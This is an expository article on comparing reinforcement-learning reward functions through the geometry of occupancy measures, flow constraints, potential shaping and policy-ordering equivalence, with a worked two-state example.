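# Comparing reward functions through the geometry of achievable behaviour

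## Rewards, policies and discounted visit counts

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number that follows each action, and the reward function is the rule that sets this number. A designer specifies the task by choosing the rule. This is easy for a board game, where a win might earn one point, but nobody knows how to write down the full rule for a household robot, and attempts can go wrong in odd ways. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a racing game in which the boat went round in circles collecting bonus items and ignored the track. Many researchers therefore learn the reward function from data, such as people's choices between pairs of behaviours or an expert's demonstrations, but a learned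 function can also be wrong.

The true reward function expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward function is the imperfect version that the agent optimises. It would be useful to know before any training whether the difference between them matters. A reward function has effects only through the behaviour it favours, so a sensible comparison needs a description of all the behaviours open to the agent and a way to calculate how much reward each one earns. In a finite environment, a behaviour can be described by a list of how often the agent takes each action in each state, and a reward function by a list of the rewards for those state-action pairs. Multiplying each frequency by its reward and adding the results gives the behaviour's total reward.

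### Environment, policy and return

The standard model is the finite Markov decision process. It has a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions and, for each state s and action a, a probability P(s′ | s,a) of moving to each state s′. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An initial distribution gives the probability of starting in each state. A discount factor γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, reduces the weight of later rewards by multiplying the reward at step t by γᵗ. The model also has a reward function R. Everything except R makes up the environment, which stays fixed when the reward function changes.

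A policy π is the agent's rule of behaviour, and it gives a probability to each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per state. The return of a policy is its expected discounted sum of rewards,

J(π) = E[ R(s₀,a₀) + γ R(s₁,a₁) + γ² R(s₂,a₂) + … ],

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, and the expectation averages over the starting state, the transitions and any randomness in the policy itself. Sorting all policies by J gives the policy ordering of a reward. Two rewards are equivalent in an environment if they produce the same ordering, and a reward is trivial if all policies tie.

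Some reward functions depend on where an action leads as well as on the action, and so have the form R(s,a,s′). In a fixed environment one can average the next state away:

R(s,a) = Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s,a) · R(s,a,s′).

Suppose that an action succeeds with probability 0.9, giving a reward of 1, and fails with probability 0.1, giving a reward of −4. Its average reward is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Replacing the reward with this average doesn't change the expected return J of any policy, because J is an expectation and the average is the expected reward at step t given the state and action at that step. The average does depend on the environment's transition probabilities. If the same action failed half the time, the average would be −1.5. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) keep the next state in the reward in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* because they want a comparison that still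 holds when the transition probabilities change. Skalse and colleagues, in their work on reward hacking, fix the environment and use the average. After averaging, a reward function is a vector with |S||A| entries, one for each state-action pair.

### The occupancy measure

The quantities on the bill are discounted visit counts. For a policy π, the occupancy measure η is the vector with entries

η(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

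Each entry η(s,a) adds up, over all time steps t, the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a, weighted by γᵗ. Equivalently, suppose that after every step the process continues with probability γ and otherwise stops for good. Step t then happens with probability γᵗ, and η(s,a) is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s before the process stops.

The entries of η sum to 1/(1−γ). At each step the agent is in one state and takes one action, so the probabilities for that step sum to 1, and the discounted total over all steps is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ). Authors differ on whether to divide by this total. Cevher (2025), in lecture slides, and *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) both multiply the sum by 1−γ, which turns the occupancy measure into a probability distribution. The factor is the same for every policy, so it never affects their ranking,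 but it can cause errors when a formula is copied from one paper into another.

What makes the occupancy measure worth defining is that the return depends on the policy only through it. The derivation takes a few lines. Write 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) for the indicator that equals 1 when the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise, and write Σₛₐ for the sum over all state-action pairs. Then

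J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ,aₜ) ]

= E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σₛₐ R(s,a) · 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) ]

= Σₛₐ R(s,a) Σₜ γᵗ E[ 1(sₜ = s, aₜ = a) ]

= Σₛₐ R(s,a) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

= Σₛₐ R(s,a) η(s,a) = η · R.

The second line rewrites the reward at step t as a sum over pairs in which all terms but one are zero. The third line moves both sums out of the expectation. Linearity of expectation justifies this for the finite sum over pairs. The infinite sum over time needs a further argument, and the lecture notes in RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem* use dominated convergence, which allows the exchange when a fixed bound covers all the partial sums. Because the environment is finite and γ is below 1, no partial sum can exceed the largest absolute reward divided by 1−γ in absolute value. The fourth line follows because the expectation of an indicator is the probability of its event.

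Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the identity J = η · R splits the evaluation of a policy into two stages. The first computes η from the policy and the environment, without using the reward, and the second computes the return as a dot product, which is linear in η. The difficulty of sequential decisions, where an action now changes which rewards are within reach later, lies entirely in the first stage, so it can be dealt with once for all reward functions. The occupancy measures of all policies form a convex polytope, a flat-sided solid, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and many earlier works note, and a reward is a linear function on that solid. *Linear Occupancy Homomorphisms for Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2026) treats the occupancy measure, rather than the policy, as the primary solution of a decision process.

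Defining policies as memoryless does not limit the returns an agent can achieve, even though a real agent could act on its whole history. RL Theory gives the theorem that, for a given starting distribution, every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some policy without memory.

### An example with two states

An environment with two states and two actions is enough to show most of what can happen. The states are 1 and 2, and the actions are S (stay) and M (move to the other state). Both actions always succeed. The discount factor is 0.5, and the agent starts in each state with probability one half. Vectors list the state-action pairs in the order 1S, 1M, 2S, 2M. A deterministic policy's two-letter name gives its action in state 1, then its action in state 2, so MS moves in state 1 and stays in state 2.

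Under the policy SM, the agent stays in state 1 and moves in state 2. If it starts in state 1, it remains there and makes 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2 discounted visits to the pair 1S. If it starts in state 2, it makes one visit to 2M and then 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 discounted visit to 1S. Averaging over the two starts gives 1.5 for 1S and 0.5 for 2M. By symmetry, MS gives 1.5 for 2S and 0.5 for 1M. Under SS, each start gives two discounted visits to its own "stay" pair, so 1S and 2S each average 1. Under MM, the agent alternates between the states. Starting in state 1 gives 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3 discounted visits to 1M and 2/3 to 2M. Starting in state 2 swaps these figures, so 1M and 2M also average 1 each.

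The true reward in this example is R0 = (0,1,0,0), which gives the agent 1 each time it moves out of state 1 and 0 otherwise. Each policy's return is therefore the second entry of its occupancy measure.

| Policy | Occupancy measure (1S, 1M, 2S, 2M) | True return |
|---|---|---|
| SS | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| MM | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| SM | (1.5, 0, 0, 0.5) | 0 |
| MS | (0, 0.5, 1.5, 0) | 0.5 |

Each vector sums to 2 because γ = 0.5. The best policy is MM, which collects the reward repeatedly by returning to state 1 and leaving it again. MS collects the reward at most once, and only if it starts in state 1.

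The example also shows why visit counts are a better description of behaviour than action probabilities. Return is a linear function of the visit counts but not of the action probabilities. Suppose a policy always stays in state 2 and is equally likely to stay or move in state 1. Its action probabilities are halfway between those of SS, which has return 0, and MS, which has return 0.5. Its return is 1/3 rather than 0.25, because an agent that stays in state 1 gets another chance to move at the next step. The policy's occupancy measure is (1/3, 1/3, 4/3, 0), which is two thirds of the way from that of SS to that of MS, and two thirds of 0.5 is 1/3.

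Four deterministic policies can be listed by hand, but this soon becomes impossible in larger environments because the number of deterministic policies is |A| raised to the power |S|. The random environments in the *STARC* paper's experiments had 32 states and 4 actions, which is small by practical standards, but each had 4³², or about 18 billion billion, deterministic policies. The occupancy measure of any one of these policies has only 128 entries.

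### Why comparing rewards entry by entry misleads

Since rewards are vectors, the obvious way to compare two of them is to take the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between entries. Skalse and colleagues give two short reasons in *STARC* why this fails. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant multiplies every return by the same constant and leaves the ordering alone, yet it can move the vector as far as one likes: 100 · R0 is at distance 99 from R0 and ranks all policies identically. In the other direction, 0.01 · R0 and −0.01 · R0 are only 0.02 apart, and they rank the policies in opposite orders, with MM at the top under one and at the bottom under the other. (A trivial reward is the exception, since a reward under which all policies tie has no order to reverse.)

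Rescaling both vectors to length 1, so that only their directions are compared, removes the effect of multiplying a reward by a positive constant but not the effect of adding one. Adding 5 to every entry of R0 gives (5,6,5,5), whose direction is about 55 degrees away from that of R0. The returns of SS, MM, SM and MS become 10, 11, 10 and 10.5, which are the old returns plus 10. Every policy has the same total number of discounted visits, so adding the same reward to every visit cannot change the ranking, and (5,6,5,5) is a perfect substitute for R0. (Adding a constant is the simplest case of potential shaping, a wider family of changes that preserve the ordering.) The vector (1,1,0,0) is closer to R0, at 45 degrees, but it is about as bad a proxy as possible. Its returns for the four policies are 1, 1, 1.5 and 0.5, so an agent that optimises it will settle on SM, whose true return of 0 is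 the lowest any policy can get.

Comparing reward functions entry by entry is misleading because part of what the entries contain never affects the difference in return between policies. A distance that includes this part will overstate the difference between some reward functions and understate it between others. How much of a reward function is irrelevant in this way depends on the environment.

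One could also test reward functions instead of comparing them directly. Checking a learned reward on held-out data shows only that it is accurate on the kind of behaviour in the data, and optimisation will move the agent away from that behaviour. The more common test is to train a policy on the learned reward and observe its behaviour. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and object that training takes a lot of computation, that a bad result may be the fault of the training algorithm rather than the reward, and that a good result can be luck. In their example, the user ranks three reachable states A, B, C in that order, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The trained agent goes to A, so the reward appears sound, but if the agent is later placed where it can't reach A, it goes to C, the worst of the three. Direct comparison avoids this problem and is still an active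 area of research; *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) is a recent example.

### Questions for someone who holds a proxy

If two rewards are equivalent in a given environment, a designer can use whichever is easier to learn from. R0 and (5,6,5,5) are equivalent in the two-state example. A procedure that checks for equivalence without listing any policies would be useful.

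Most proxies will fail it, so it is useful to know how bad the swap could be. The usual measure is regret, the true return lost by choosing one policy over another. If an agent with the proxy (1,1,0,0) goes from MM to SM, its proxy return rises from 1 to 1.5 while its true return falls from 1 to 0. The regret is 1, the entire gap between the best and the worst policy. Gleave and colleagues bound the regret when each of the two policies is optimal for its own reward, whereas the *STARC* paper considers any pair of policies in which the second does at least as well as the first on the proxy. The wider definition seems more useful because training often stops well short of an optimum.

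Skalse and colleagues ask, "When is it safe to optimise a proxy?", and the answer can depend on the amount of optimisation as well as on the proxy. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study cases in which the true return rises at first, as the agent gets better at the proxy, and later falls. Training should ideally stop when the true return peaks, but a designer who sees only the proxy has to choose a stopping point from some estimate of how far the two rewards disagree. If the designer stops early to be safe, they might miss further gains in the true return.

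## Constructing the set of achievable occupancy measures

The set Ω of all achievable occupancy measures contains exactly the vectors that have no negative entries and satisfy one linear equation per state. These conditions define Ω without working through policies one by one, which would be impossible because there are infinitely many randomised policies.

### The flow constraints

Every visit to a state is either the start of a run or an arrival from the previous step. Write μ(s′) for the probability of starting in state s′. Then for each state s′,

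Σₐ η(s′,a) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛₐ P(s′ | s,a) η(s,a).

The left side is the total discounted number of visits to s′. The first term on the right counts visits at step 0, and the second counts visits at later steps. Each visit to (s,a) leads to s′ with probability P(s′ | s,a), and the arrival has γ times the weight of that visit because it comes one step later. Researchers call these equations the flow constraints, or Bellman flow equations.

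To see that every policy satisfies them, start from the fact that for t ≥ 1

Pr(sₜ = s′) = Σₛₐ P(s′ | s,a) Pr(sₜ₋₁ = s, aₜ₋₁ = a).

Multiplying both sides by γᵗ and summing over t from 1 onwards turns the left side into the discounted visits to s′ after the start, and the right side into γ Σₛₐ P(s′ | s,a) η(s,a). Adding the step-0 term μ(s′) to both sides gives the constraint. The derivation also holds for policies with memory.

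Moving all the unknowns to the left side of the equations gives Aη = μ. The matrix A has a row for each state and a column for each state-action pair, and its entry in row s′ and column (s,a) is 1(s = s′) − γP(s′ | s,a). *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* derives the same system with (1−γ)μ in place of μ, because its occupancy measures sum to 1.

In the two-state example the rows of A, with columns in the order 1S, 1M, 2S, 2M, are

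state 1: (0.5, 1, 0, −0.5)

state 2: (0, −0.5, 0.5, 1)

and both right-hand sides are 0.5. A visit to 1S counts as one visit to state 1 but also sends half a discounted visit back there, which leaves 0.5. A visit to 2M sends half a visit to state 1, hence the −0.5. For the policy MS, with occupancy measure (0, 0.5, 1.5, 0), the first row gives 0.5 and the second gives −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5, as required.

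Each column of A sums to 1−γ, so adding up the rows of Aη = μ gives (1−γ) Σₛₐ η(s,a) = 1. The total of η therefore needs no separate constraint.

### Recovering the policy

The converse is the more surprising half: any non-negative solution of Aη = μ is the occupancy measure of some policy. Let d(s) = Σₐ η(s,a) be the solution's total for state s, and define

π(a | s) = η(s,a) / d(s) wherever d(s) > 0,

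with any action probabilities at all where d(s) = 0. Since η(s,a) = d(s) π(a | s), the flow constraints become

d(s′) = μ(s′) + γ Σₛ d(s) Pπ(s′ | s),

where Pπ(s′ | s) is the probability of going from s to s′ under π. The true visit counts of π satisfy these same equations. If the equations have only one solution, then d must be the visit counts of π, and η must be its occupancy measure.

These equations have only one solution. Let e be the difference between two solutions. The μ terms cancel, so e(s′) = γ Σₛ e(s) Pπ(s′ | s). Taking absolute values and summing over s′ gives Σ|e| ≤ γ Σ|e|, so e = 0 because γ < 1. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses the same approach without discounting, so it has to assume instead that the chain of states under each policy settles into a unique long-run distribution.

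Karwowski and colleagues print the recovery formula with what seems to be a mistaken extra factor of 1−γ in front of η(s,a). This makes the action probabilities in a state add up to 1−γ (one half in the two-state example) instead of 1. Normalising the occupancy measure doesn't fix this, because a common factor cancels between numerator and denominator. Their closed expression for the occupancy measure of a given policy also omits a γ, which leaves a matrix that can't be inverted. Neither mistake affects their theorems, but both would break a program that copied the formulas.

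Putting the two halves together,

Ω = { η : Aη = μ, η ≥ 0 }.

Finding the best policy for a reward R means maximising η · R over this set, which is a linear program because the objective is linear and the constraints are linear equations and inequalities. Karwowski and colleagues take the program and the two-way correspondence from Puterman's 1994 textbook *Markov Decision Processes*, and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* cites a survey by Kallenberg from the same year. Researchers who study constrained decision problems, such as maximising one reward while keeping a cost below a limit, use the same set because each limit only adds another linear inequality. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends the approach to countably many states and actions, but the linear program then has countably many variables.

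### Splitting a policy into deterministic ones

The flow constraints describe Ω by the conditions its points must satisfy. Ω is also the convex hull of the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies, which is the set of all their weighted averages. Karwowski and colleagues prove this by splitting off one deterministic policy at a time, an argument close to a lemma in Feinberg and Rothblum's *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (2012).

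Let π be a policy whose occupancy measure η does not come from any deterministic policy. In each state that π visits, pick one action with η(s,a) > 0, and in the remaining states pick any action. These choices define a deterministic policy, whose occupancy measure we call x. The deterministic policy starts from the same states as π and, in the states π visits, takes only actions that π also takes, so x is positive only at state-action pairs where η is positive.

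Now subtract as much of x from η as possible. Let α be the largest number for which η − αx has no negative entry; it is the smallest ratio η(s,a)/x(s,a) over the pairs that x visits. It is above 0, and it must be below 1, because η and x have the same total. (If η − x had no negative entries, they would all have to be zero, and η would be deterministic after all.) Rescale what is left:

y = (η − αx) / (1−α).

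The vector y has no negative entries, and Ay = (μ − αμ)/(1−α) = μ, so y lies in Ω. Hence η = αx + (1−α)y is a weighted average of a deterministic point and another achievable point. At least one entry that was positive in η is zero in y. If y is not deterministic, we can split it the same way. Each split reduces the number of positive entries, so the process must end, and it can only end at a deterministic policy.

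In the two-state example, the uniform policy takes each action with probability one half and has occupancy measure (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Splitting off SM, with x = (1.5, 0, 0, 0.5), gives the ratios 1/3 and 1, so α = 1/3 and y = (0, 0.75, 0.75, 0.5). Splitting off MM from y gives α = 1/2 and leaves (0, 0.5, 1.5, 0), which is the occupancy measure of MS. The uniform policy's occupancy measure is therefore the average of those of SM, MM and MS. It is also the average of those of SS and MM, so the weights are not unique.

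*On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, 2008) bounds the number of deterministic policies needed to write η as a weighted average of their occupancy measures. If the number of state-action pairs η uses exceeds the number of states it visits by m, then m + 1 deterministic policies are enough, and they can be ordered so that each differs from the next in a single state. The uniform policy has m = 4 − 2 = 2, and the sequence SM, MM, MS has exactly m + 1 = 3 policies. Some of the weights in such a sequence may have to be zero. In the paper's example, which also has two states and a discount factor of 0.5, no action leaves the current state, and splitting the uniform policy gives the weights 1/2, 0 and 1/2.

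The corners of Ω are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies, although several policies can share a corner. To see that each one is a corner, suppose it were an average of two other points of Ω, with positive weights. Both points would have to be zero wherever it is zero, so the policies that produce them would take only the deterministic policy's actions in the states they visit. Those policies would then have the same occupancy measure as the deterministic policy, which contradicts the assumption that the two points were different from it.

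### Mixing occupancy measures and averaging action probabilities

An agent can achieve a weighted average of occupancy measures by drawing one of the corresponding policies at random before the first step, with the weights as probabilities, and following it for the whole run. *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes such finite mixtures as adding an initial randomisation step. The agent has to remember which policy it drew, but policies with memory also satisfy the flow constraints, so the division formula gives a memoryless policy with the same occupancy measure. *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (2018) uses the same division for a much wider class of processes.

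Averaging the policies' action probabilities amounts to drawing a policy afresh at every step, which differs from drawing one at the start and keeping it. With equal weights on SM and MS, a single draw at the start gives the average of their occupancy measures, (0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25). Dividing each entry by the total for its state shows that the matching memoryless policy moves with probability 1/4 in each state. Averaging the action probabilities gives the uniform policy, which moves with probability 1/2 in each state. The true return is 0.25 for the single draw and 0.5 for the uniform policy.

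The difference arises because the two policies spend their time in different places. SM makes 1.5 discounted visits to state 1 and MS makes only 0.5, so after a single draw, a visit to state 1 is three times as likely to come from SM, which stays there. For two policies π₁ and π₂ with state totals d₁ and d₂ and weights w and 1−w, the memoryless policy that matches the single draw is

π(a | s) = [ w d₁(s) π₁(a | s) + (1−w) d₂(s) π₂(a | s) ] / [ w d₁(s) + (1−w) d₂(s) ].

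The policy whose occupancy measure is a mixture of two policies' occupancy measures averages their action probabilities with weights that vary from state to state. It matches the plain average only in states that the two policies visit equally often or in which they act the same way.

Two policies share a point of Ω exactly when they agree in every state they visit. The division formula recovers the action probabilities in every visited state, so policies with the same occupancy measure must agree in those states. Conversely, policies that agree there produce the same runs, and so have the same return. *Priced Motion Through Optimal Faces* (2026), which works with fixed-length episodes, treats such policies as one point and measures the distance between policies by the distance between their occupancy measures.

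Ω has fewer corners than there are deterministic policies when some of those policies share an occupancy measure. Suppose that the agent in the two-state example always started in state 1. SS and SM would then both give (2, 0, 0, 0), because an agent that stays in state 1 never reaches state 2. MS would give (0, 1, 1, 0) and MM would give (0, 4/3, 0, 2/3), so Ω would have three corners for four deterministic policies. *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes* (2025) shows that, for finite horizons, the number of corners equals the number of deterministic policies under a regularity condition and can be smaller without it.

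### Dimension, direction space and span

The |S| equations that an occupancy measure must satisfy are linearly independent. If we pick one action in each state and keep only the matching |S| columns of A, we get a square matrix, which is invertible by the same argument that showed the visit counts to be unique. So A has rank |S|, and its kernel, the set of vectors v with Av = 0, has dimension |S||A| − |S| = |S|(|A|−1).

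Whether Ω fills all of these dimensions depends on which states the agent can reach. Suppose that γ > 0 and that each state can be reached under some policy. A policy that gives every action a positive probability then visits every state-action pair, so its occupancy measure has no zero entries. A small enough step from that measure along any vector in the kernel, in either direction, keeps every entry positive and so stays in Ω. The dimension of Ω is therefore |S|(|A|−1), which is 2 in the two-state example.

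If no policy can reach a state, that state's entries are zero throughout Ω, so each such state lowers the dimension of Ω by |A|−1. The kernel of A does not shrink, however. For example, if we add a third state with two actions to the two-state example, and the agent can neither start there nor get there from the other states, the kernel has dimension 3 while Ω stays two-dimensional. Comparing rewards over the whole kernel would then count differences in state 3, which no agent ever reaches. Deleting unreachable states before building A avoids this. Karwowski and colleagues allow for unreachable states in their appendix, where they claim only that the dimension of Ω is at most |S|(|A|−1).

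With unreachable states out of the way, three flat spaces surround Ω and are easy to confuse:

| Space | Definition | Dimension | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affine hull | all η with Aη = μ | \|S\|(\|A\|−1) | 2 |
| Direction space D | all v with Av = 0 | \|S\|(\|A\|−1) | 2 |
| Linear span | all linear combinations of points in Ω | \|S\|(\|A\|−1) + 1 | 3 |

The affine hull is the smallest flat surface that contains Ω. It does not contain the origin, because the entries of every η sum to 1/(1−γ). The direction space D is the parallel surface through the origin, and it contains every difference between two occupancy measures. The span contains D and one extra dimension, from the origin to Ω. No change of policy moves an occupancy measure in that extra direction alone. Karwowski and colleagues define their projection of rewards as a projection onto the span. The ranking of policies depends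 only on the part of a reward in D, so projecting onto the larger space can make equivalent rewards look different.

The matrix A contains the transition probabilities and the discount factor but not the starting distribution, so changing where the agent starts does not change D as long as every state remains reachable. It can still change the shape of Ω, as the three-cornered version of the example shows.

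### The two-state example as a kite

In the two-state example D is a plane, so Ω can be drawn on paper. The vectors (−1, 1, −1, 1) and (−3, 1, 3, −1) both satisfy Av = 0, and their dot product is 3 + 1 − 3 − 1 = 0, so they form an orthogonal basis of D. Their lengths are 2 and √20. Dividing each by its length gives axes that preserve distances, and the uniform policy's point (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) makes a natural centre. The coordinates of any η are then

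horizontal: (−η(1S) + η(1M) − η(2S) + η(2M)) / 2

vertical: (−3η(1S) + η(1M) + 3η(2S) − η(2M)) / √20.

(Subtracting the centre makes no difference to these formulas, because its dot product with each basis vector is 0.)

| Policy | Horizontal | Vertical |
|---|---|---|
| SS | −1 | 0 |
| SM | −0.5 | −1.118 |
| MM | 1 | 0 |
| MS | −0.5 | 1.118 |

Joined in this order, the four points form a kite, with two sides of length 1.22 meeting at SS and two of length 1.87 meeting at MM. The horizontal coordinate is half the difference between the numbers of moves and stays. The vertical coordinate is 1.118 times the difference between the numbers of visits to state 2 and state 1. MM and SS lie on the horizontal axis because they divide their time equally between the states. To spend as much time as possible in one state, the agent must stay in it and move out of the other.

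Each side of the kite is the set of points where one entry of η is zero. For example, along the side from SS to SM, the agent never moves out of state 1. The diagonals cross at (−0.5, 0), so picking SM or MS with equal probability gives the same occupancy measure as picking SS with probability 3/4 and MM with probability 1/4.

### Restricted policy classes

So far the agent could use any policy. A neural network of fixed size can usually express only some of them, and the occupancy measures it can achieve form a subset of Ω that need not be convex.

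The kite is large enough to show this. Suppose that the agent heads for state 1 with probability p and for state 2 with probability 1−p, whatever state it is in. With p = 1 this is SM, and with p = 0 it is MS. The discounted visits after the first step total 1, and a share p of them fall on state 1, so the state totals are 0.5 + p and 1.5 − p. The coordinates work out as

horizontal: −(1−2p)²/2, vertical: 1.118 (1−2p).

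As p varies, the point follows a parabola from SM through the centre of the kite to MS. The halfway point between SM and MS is in Ω but not on the curve, so no policy in this class achieves it. If the agent must instead move with the same probability q in both states, the achievable set is the straight diagonal from SS to MM, which does contain the halfway point between its ends.

On the parabola, the best policy can be stochastic, even though some deterministic policy is always optimal over all policies. The true return on the parabola is (0.5 + p)(1−p), which peaks at 0.5625 when p = 1/4, while the two deterministic policies in the class earn 0 and 0.5. A linear function can also have a local maximum on the parabola that is below its global maximum, which cannot happen on a convex set. Under the reward (1, 0, 1.2, 0), SM earns 1.5 and MS earns 1.8, and every other policy near SM in the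 class earns less than SM. An agent that starts at p = 0.6 and improves in small steps will reach SM and stop there.

Banijamali, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing over a Restricted Policy Class in MDPs*, study classes of this kind, in which the agent draws one of m given policies afresh at every step with fixed weights. They prove that deciding whether any choice of weights brings the expected cost below a target is NP-hard, so an efficient method for every case is very unlikely to exist. Optimising over all policies, a far larger set, takes only polynomial time because that problem is convex. To get around the difficulty, they search over linear combinations of the m occupancy measures, set negative entries to zero, and turn the result into a policy by division. Their guarantee is useful mainly when the given policies visit much the same states and actions.

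A network flexible enough to approximate every policy avoids the first difficulty, since it can get arbitrarily close to any point of Ω. But training adjusts the network's parameters rather than η itself, and *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* describes the map from parameters to occupancy measures as highly non-convex. The identity J = η · R holds for any class of policies, but results that also need Ω to be convex or every direction in D to be available hold only approximately for a network.

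### The set of value functions

Much of reinforcement learning uses value functions instead of occupancy measures, but the set of achievable value functions may not be convex, unlike the set of occupancy measures. A policy's value function lists its expected return from each starting state, so it has only |S| entries. *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proves that the value functions of all policies form a polytope in a loose sense, meaning a finite union of convex pieces, which may even cross itself. If policies agree in all states but one, however, their value functions lie on a line segment.

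A small change to the true reward produces a crossing in the two-state example. With a penalty of 0.2 for each move out of state 2, the reward is (0, 1, 0, −0.2), and the values from states 1 and 2 are (0, 0) for SS, (0, −0.2) for SM, (1, 0) for MS and (1.2, 0.4) for MM. The set of achievable values is a bow tie, two triangles that meet at (0.4, 0). No memoryless policy achieves the halfway point between SM and MS, (0.5, −0.1). An agent that chose between SM and MS by a coin toss at the start would have these values, but a memoryless policy would have to match its return from both starting states at once. Matching the agent's occupancy measure is easier because it involves only one starting distribution. The value functions also change with the reward, while the kite is the same for every reward.

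## Testing whether two rewards rank all policies alike

A ranking of policies depends only on differences in return. For two policies π and π′ with occupancy measures η and η′, the difference under a reward R is (η − η′) · R, and η − η′ always lies in the direction space D. Now split R into its orthogonal projection onto D, the projected reward r, and a remainder perpendicular to D. The remainder contributes nothing to the difference, so

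J(π) − J(π′) = (η − η′) · r.

Two rewards R₁ and R₂ therefore rank all policies the same way exactly when their projected rewards r₁ and r₂ are positive multiples of each other or are both zero.

If r₂ = c r₁ with c > 0, then R₁ and R₂ rank all policies alike, because every difference in return under R₂ is c times the difference under R₁ and so has the same sign. If both projected rewards are zero, all policies tie under both rewards.

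For the other direction, start from a policy that gives every action a positive probability. If every state is reachable, a short enough step from its occupancy measure along any vector in D stays inside Ω. Suppose first that r₁ is zero and r₂ is not. All policies tie under R₁, but a step along r₂ raises the return under R₂, so the orderings differ. Suppose next that both are non-zero and point in different directions, at an angle θ. Divide each by its length to get unit vectors u₁ and u₂, and step along v = u₂ − u₁, which also lies in D. Then

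v · u₂ = 1 − cos θ > 0 and v · u₁ = cos θ − 1 < 0,

so the step raises the return under R₂ and lowers it under R₁. The orderings differ again, which completes the proof.

The last step also shows that if two rewards are not equivalent and neither is trivial, some change of policy is an improvement under one and a loss under the other. Skalse, Howe and colleagues reached the same conclusion in their work on reward hacking.

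If r₂ = c r₁, then J₂ = c J₁ + b for some constant b, so two rewards that order all policies alike must also give the same relative sizes for the gaps between them. This is because the ordering includes randomised policies. Two rewards can rank every deterministic policy alike and still rank randomised ones differently. In the two-state example, the rewards (0, 1, 0, −0.2) and (0, 1, 0, −0.4) both rank the deterministic policies MM, MS, SS, SM from best to worst. The policy that moves with probability 3/4 in each state has occupancy measure (0.25, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75), and its return is 0.6 under the first reward and 0.45 under the second. MS earns 0.5 under both, so the randomised policy ranks above MS under the first reward and below it under the second.

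### What the projection removes

D is the kernel of the matrix A from the flow constraints, so the vectors perpendicular to D are the combinations of the rows of A. Give the row for each state s the weight φ(s). The combination Aᵀφ then has the entries

φ(s) − γ Σ over s′ of P(s′ | s,a) φ(s′).

With Φ = −φ, this becomes γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s), which is the expected value of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) when the agent takes action a in state s. Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, where the potential Φ is any function of the states. The projection therefore removes exactly what potential shaping can add to a reward, as Karwowski and colleagues note in an appendix.

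Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. Designers use it to give a learning agent hints. If the only reward is at the end of a maze, a potential that rises towards the exit gives the agent some reward for each step in the right direction. A careless hint can change the task, as the bonus items did in the boat race, but a hint in the form of potential shaping cannot. Over a whole run it adds

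[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, leaving only −Φ(s₀). The agent loses the shaping reward it gained by approaching the exit if it turns round. Since no policy controls the starting state, shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, −Σ μ(s)Φ(s). The flow constraints give the same answer, because the expected shaping reward is −AᵀΦ and η · (−AᵀΦ) = −(Aη) · Φ = −μ · Φ.

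Adding a constant k to every reward corresponds to setting Φ to −k/(1−γ) in every state. In the two-state example, setting Φ = −10 in both states turns R0 into the vector (5,6,5,5), which is why every return rose by 10.

The matrix A has rank |S|, so shaping accounts for |S| of the |S||A| dimensions of a reward vector, and the other |S|(|A|−1) belong to D. Shaping does not affect the ranking, and its share of the dimensions shrinks as the number of actions per state grows.

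### The equivalence theorem

The reward vectors used so far already average over the next state, so two different rewards of the form R(s,a,s′) can also be equivalent because their averages match. Next-state redistribution (the papers call it S′-redistribution) changes the rewards for the possible next states while keeping the expected reward of each state-action pair the same. The earlier action with a 0.9 chance of success earned 1 for success and −4 for failure, an average of 0.5. A reward of 0 for success and 5 for failure has the same average, so it produces the same return for every policy, although a reader would think the designer wanted the action to fail. Redistribution can also change the reward of an impossible transition to any number.

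Skalse and Abate (2022) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, when all states are reachable, two rewards have the same policy ordering if and only if they differ by potential shaping, next-state redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. This theorem follows from the pieces above. By the test, two rewards are equivalent exactly when r₂ = c r₁ for some c > 0 (c = 1 works if both are zero). This holds exactly when R₂ − cR₁, after averaging, is perpendicular to D, and therefore equals the expected value of some shaping reward. R₂ then has the same averages as cR₁ plus that shaping reward, so R₂ and this sum differ only by redistribution.

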